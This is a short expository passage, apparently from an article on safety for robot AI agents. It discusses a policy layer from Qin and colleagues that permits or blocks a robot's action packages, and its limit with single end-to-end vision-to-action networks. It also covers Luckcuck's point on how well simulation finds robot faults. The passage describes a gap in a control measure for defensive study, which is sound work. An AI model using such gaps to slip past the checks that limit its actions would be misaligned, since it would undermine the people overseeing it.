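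Qin and colleagues describe the layer as independent of the agent's model, and a developer can change its policy for a new workplace without retraining the agent. But the layer still depends on the robot's abilities being divided into packages. Some newer robots use one network to turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. A developer could wrap that network as a single package, but the layer could then only allow all of the robot's movements or stop them all, unless it had another way to tell them apart.

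Simulation can be surprisingly reliable for finding software faults in robots. Luckcuck cites a study in which a crude simulation could reproduce 32 of the 33 faults found in a robot's field test. But reproducing a known fault is easier than predicting a new one, and a simulation can be reset to undo damage that would be permanent in reality, such as a dropped glass breaking.
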